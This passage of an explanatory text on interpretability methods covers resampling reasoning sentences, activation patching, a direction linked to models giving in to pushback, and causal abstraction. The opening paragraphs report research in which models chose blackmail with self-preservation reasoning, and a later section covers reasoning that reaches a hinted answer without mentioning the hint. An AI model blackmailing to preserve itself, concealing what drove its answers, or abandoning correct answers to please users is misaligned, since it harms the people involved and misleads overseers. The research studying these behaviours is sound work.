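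Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences about planned actions had a larger effect. That result partly follows from the method, since a run is unlikely to end in blackmail once the researchers have removed every statement of a plan to blackmail. The small effect of self-preservation sentences is more informative, though a model could be influenced by something it never writes down.

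In the same scenario, the researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences and ones taken from other runs had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences that the model generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The immediate responses differed less, with the model changing its plan after 67.4% of the sentences generated at that point and 62.0% to 64.7% of the others.

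#### Reasoning moved to another prompt

Macar and colleagues also moved reasoning from one prompt to another. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and chose 40 pieces of reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the opening sentences of each piece after the same question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, so the bias seems to have spread through the reasoning rather than entering at one step.

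The experiment moved only reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hint. Reasoning that reached the same answer without a hint would probably also have led to that answer when moved. Moving a random sample of reasoning written with and without the hint would give a fairer estimate of how much of the hint's effect passes through the text.

### Activation patching

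Activation patching makes the same kind of transfer with a network's internal numbers. Take the earlier prompt about Mary and John at the store, which ends "John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A second prompt has "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so the right continuation is "John". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. To test one attention head:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the head's output.
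2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the scores for "Mary" and "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the scores move toward those of the clean run.

A common measure is

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". If the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run 0, the head restores half the difference.

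Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, called denoising, resembles a repair. Copying them in the other direction, called noising, resembles a knockout that replaces the original activations with misleading ones. The two methods can pick out different components, for example when two attention heads both carry the relevant information.

| How the model uses A and B | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
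|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No change, because B is still wrong | The answer changes |
| Either is enough | The clean answer returns | No change, because B is still right |

Using only denoising would miss A in the first case, and using only noising would miss it in the second. Both methods miss components that do the same thing in both runs. For example, a head that detects that the next word should be a name may be essential, but copying its output between these two prompts changes nothing.

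#### Why a clean value is not ground truth

A clean activation is only what the network computed for another prompt, so it isn't guaranteed to be correct, as an oracle's output is. If the network gets the clean prompt wrong, patching may copy the error. Even when the clean answer is right, the copied value can't count as the component's correct output, because nobody has established what the component's task was.

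The copied value may also contain far more than one stage's result. In an extreme case of this leakage, copying everything in the last layer at the position where the model predicts the next word always restores the clean answer, because that layer already contains it. So when the share restored is high, the copied numbers are enough to change the answer in this setting, but the network may have calculated the answer elsewhere.

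It also matters how information leaves a location. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three knockouts in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. They replaced the activations for a relevant object with the average over the image, blocked the direct route from the object to the answer position, or switched off one layer's further processing at the object or answer position. Each knockout applied to one layer at a time, so information could still take other routes.

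They link failures to select an object mainly to the further processing, and failures on questions with several spatial relations mainly to direct reading in late layers. These links come from comparing knockout effects on questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, and the two sets may also differ in difficulty. Showing that a faulty component caused the wrong answers would require a repair experiment.

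### A direction linked to giving in to pushback

An internal quantity can be a direction in a layer's activations rather than a whole component. The activations at one position are a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. A direction in that space might correspond to some property of the model's behavior. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction linked to giving in, where a model answers correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user objects.

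They gave eight Qwen and Llama models 568 trivia questions and four kinds of objection: simple doubt, an appeal to authority, an emotional reaction and an appeal to other people's opinions. For each question where the model gave in to some objections and resisted others, they subtracted the average activations when it resisted from the average when it gave in. The direction is the average of these differences.

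#### The validation gate

Before removing a direction, Aamir and Bin Adil required it to pass a test they had fixed in advance. They calculated the direction from all the questions but one, used it to score the runs on the question left out, and repeated this for every question. The scores had to separate runs in which the model gave in from runs in which it resisted, with an AUROC of at least 0.70. The AUROC is the chance that a random run of the first kind scores higher than a random run of the second, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC also had to exceed a threshold based on shuffled outcome labels.

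Only the three models with more than 3 billion parameters passed. A positive control used the same procedure to find a direction that separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one. This direction separated them perfectly in every model, so a broken procedure doesn't explain the failures.

To remove a direction r of length 1 from activations x, the researchers replaced x at every layer with

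x − (x · r) r,

which sets the part of x along r to zero. Zero is not necessarily a neutral value for this part, as with other ablations. They tested the effect on questions they had not used to find the direction.

| Model | AUROC | Gave in before removal | Change after removal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
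| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction prevented about a quarter of the cases in which the model gave in. The model also didn't withdraw its answers more often, so it seems to have kept more of the correct ones.

#### What the negative control can show

Qwen2.5-1.5B served as the negative control because its direction had failed the gate. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that removing the direction from this model had no effect, and so the procedure doesn't simply disrupt a model. But the control's interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, the same as the main result, so the control is compatible with either no effect or an equally large one.

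The placebo also comes from a different model, which could respond differently from Qwen2.5-7B to any disturbance. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself would be a better placebo.

Aamir and Bin Adil also argue that removing a direction has a larger effect the further its AUROC is above the gate's threshold. Llama-3.1-8B barely passed the gate and showed no fall, and chance would not easily explain the difference between its result and Qwen2.5-7B's. But only one of three models showed a clear effect, and the models differ in family and size as well as AUROC. Qwen2.5-14B passed with an AUROC of 0.720, but the researchers postponed its removal test to limit spending.

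The direction may partly reflect the wording of the objections. Each question had only one run per kind of objection, so for any given question, the runs in which a model gave in always followed different kinds of objection from the runs in which it resisted. Some attention heads in the first layer could separate the two outcomes, though the model can hardly have made a decision by then. To check, the researchers calculated a separate direction for each kind of objection. These directions all pointed at least slightly the same way, so wording is unlikely to explain everything.

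#### Measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil also report five technical choices that affected their results.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Using less precise arithmetic | About one outcome label in ten changed |
| Counting withdrawn answers as giving in | A comparison of emotional and simple objections changed direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Leaving out a request to reconsider | Many models disputed the objection itself, which accounted for 50% to 99% of apparent withdrawals |
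| Using software that can overwrite activations | Llama-3.1-8B got stuck repeating itself in 13% of runs, compared with under 1% in ordinary software |
| Reusing a threshold designed for layers on individual heads | The best head in Qwen2.5-7B failed, although it passed a stricter test designed for hundreds of heads |

The repetition matters most for the removal experiment. It was equally common with and without the direction, so it doesn't bias the comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, but it means the model was behaving abnormally during the test.

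A language model also judged the outcomes and agreed with one of the researchers on 81% of 200 sampled runs. Those runs came from two small models, so they don't show how accurate the judge was on runs from Qwen2.5-7B.

### When an internal quantity counts as a stage

A stage has an output with a meaning, and changing that output should change the result in a predictable way. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, turns this into a formal criterion. It compares a network with a simple program that is supposed to describe it. Let X be a variable in the program, and let τ be a rule that translates the network's activations a into values of X. The program describes this part of the network if, for every input and every value of a that the network can produce,

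network's answer under do(activations = a) = program's answer under do(X = τ(a)).

The answers must therefore match both in ordinary runs and when a researcher intervenes. If a full description has several variables, the answers must also match when the researcher changes more than one of them at once.

Suppose a network solves problems about boxes of pens with a few loose pens added, and a researcher thinks that certain activations hold the number of pens in the boxes. The program would be

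```
in_boxes = boxes * pens_per_box
answer   = in_boxes + loose_pens
```

The first problem has 12 boxes of 8 pens and 5 loose pens, so the answer is 101. The second has 10 boxes of 6 pens and 7 loose pens, so the answer is 67. The researcher copies the activations from the second run into the first run. If those activations hold only the number of pens in the boxes, the network should now add 60 and 5 and answer 65.

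| Network's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 65 | The activations work as the program predicts |
| 67 | They also carry the loose pens or the final answer |
| 101 | The network ignores them or recovers the original number elsewhere |
| Anything else | They mean something different, or the copying disrupted the network |

This test is stricter than ordinary activation patching because the predicted answer, 65, was not the answer in either original run, so copying a finished answer can't produce it. The researcher repeats the test on many pairs of problems and reports how often the network's answer matches the program's.

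A high match rate is convincing only with some safeguards. The researcher should choose the activations and the translation rule on one set of problems and test them on another. The rule should be simple, because a complicated one could do the calculation itself. The problems should also distinguish between rival programs. If every problem had the same number of loose pens, for example, the researcher couldn't tell the number in the boxes from the final answer. Random activations of the same size should give a much lower match rate.

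Written reasoning is easier to test this way, because a researcher can read a sentence and work out what should follow from it. In the television problem, changing 24% to 20% should have led to 6%, and it did. The robot that picked up the cream cheese box also acted on the changed words. These are single examples, so a researcher would have to count how often such predictions come true before calling a sentence a stage.

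The direction in Qwen2.5-7B is further from meeting the criterion. Aamir and Bin Adil used it to predict fairly well whether the model would give in, and removing it made the model give in less often. But they had no program to predict what should happen at other values along the direction, and they didn't test whether adding to it makes the model give in more. Their results support a causal role for the direction in one model but don't show that it is a stage.
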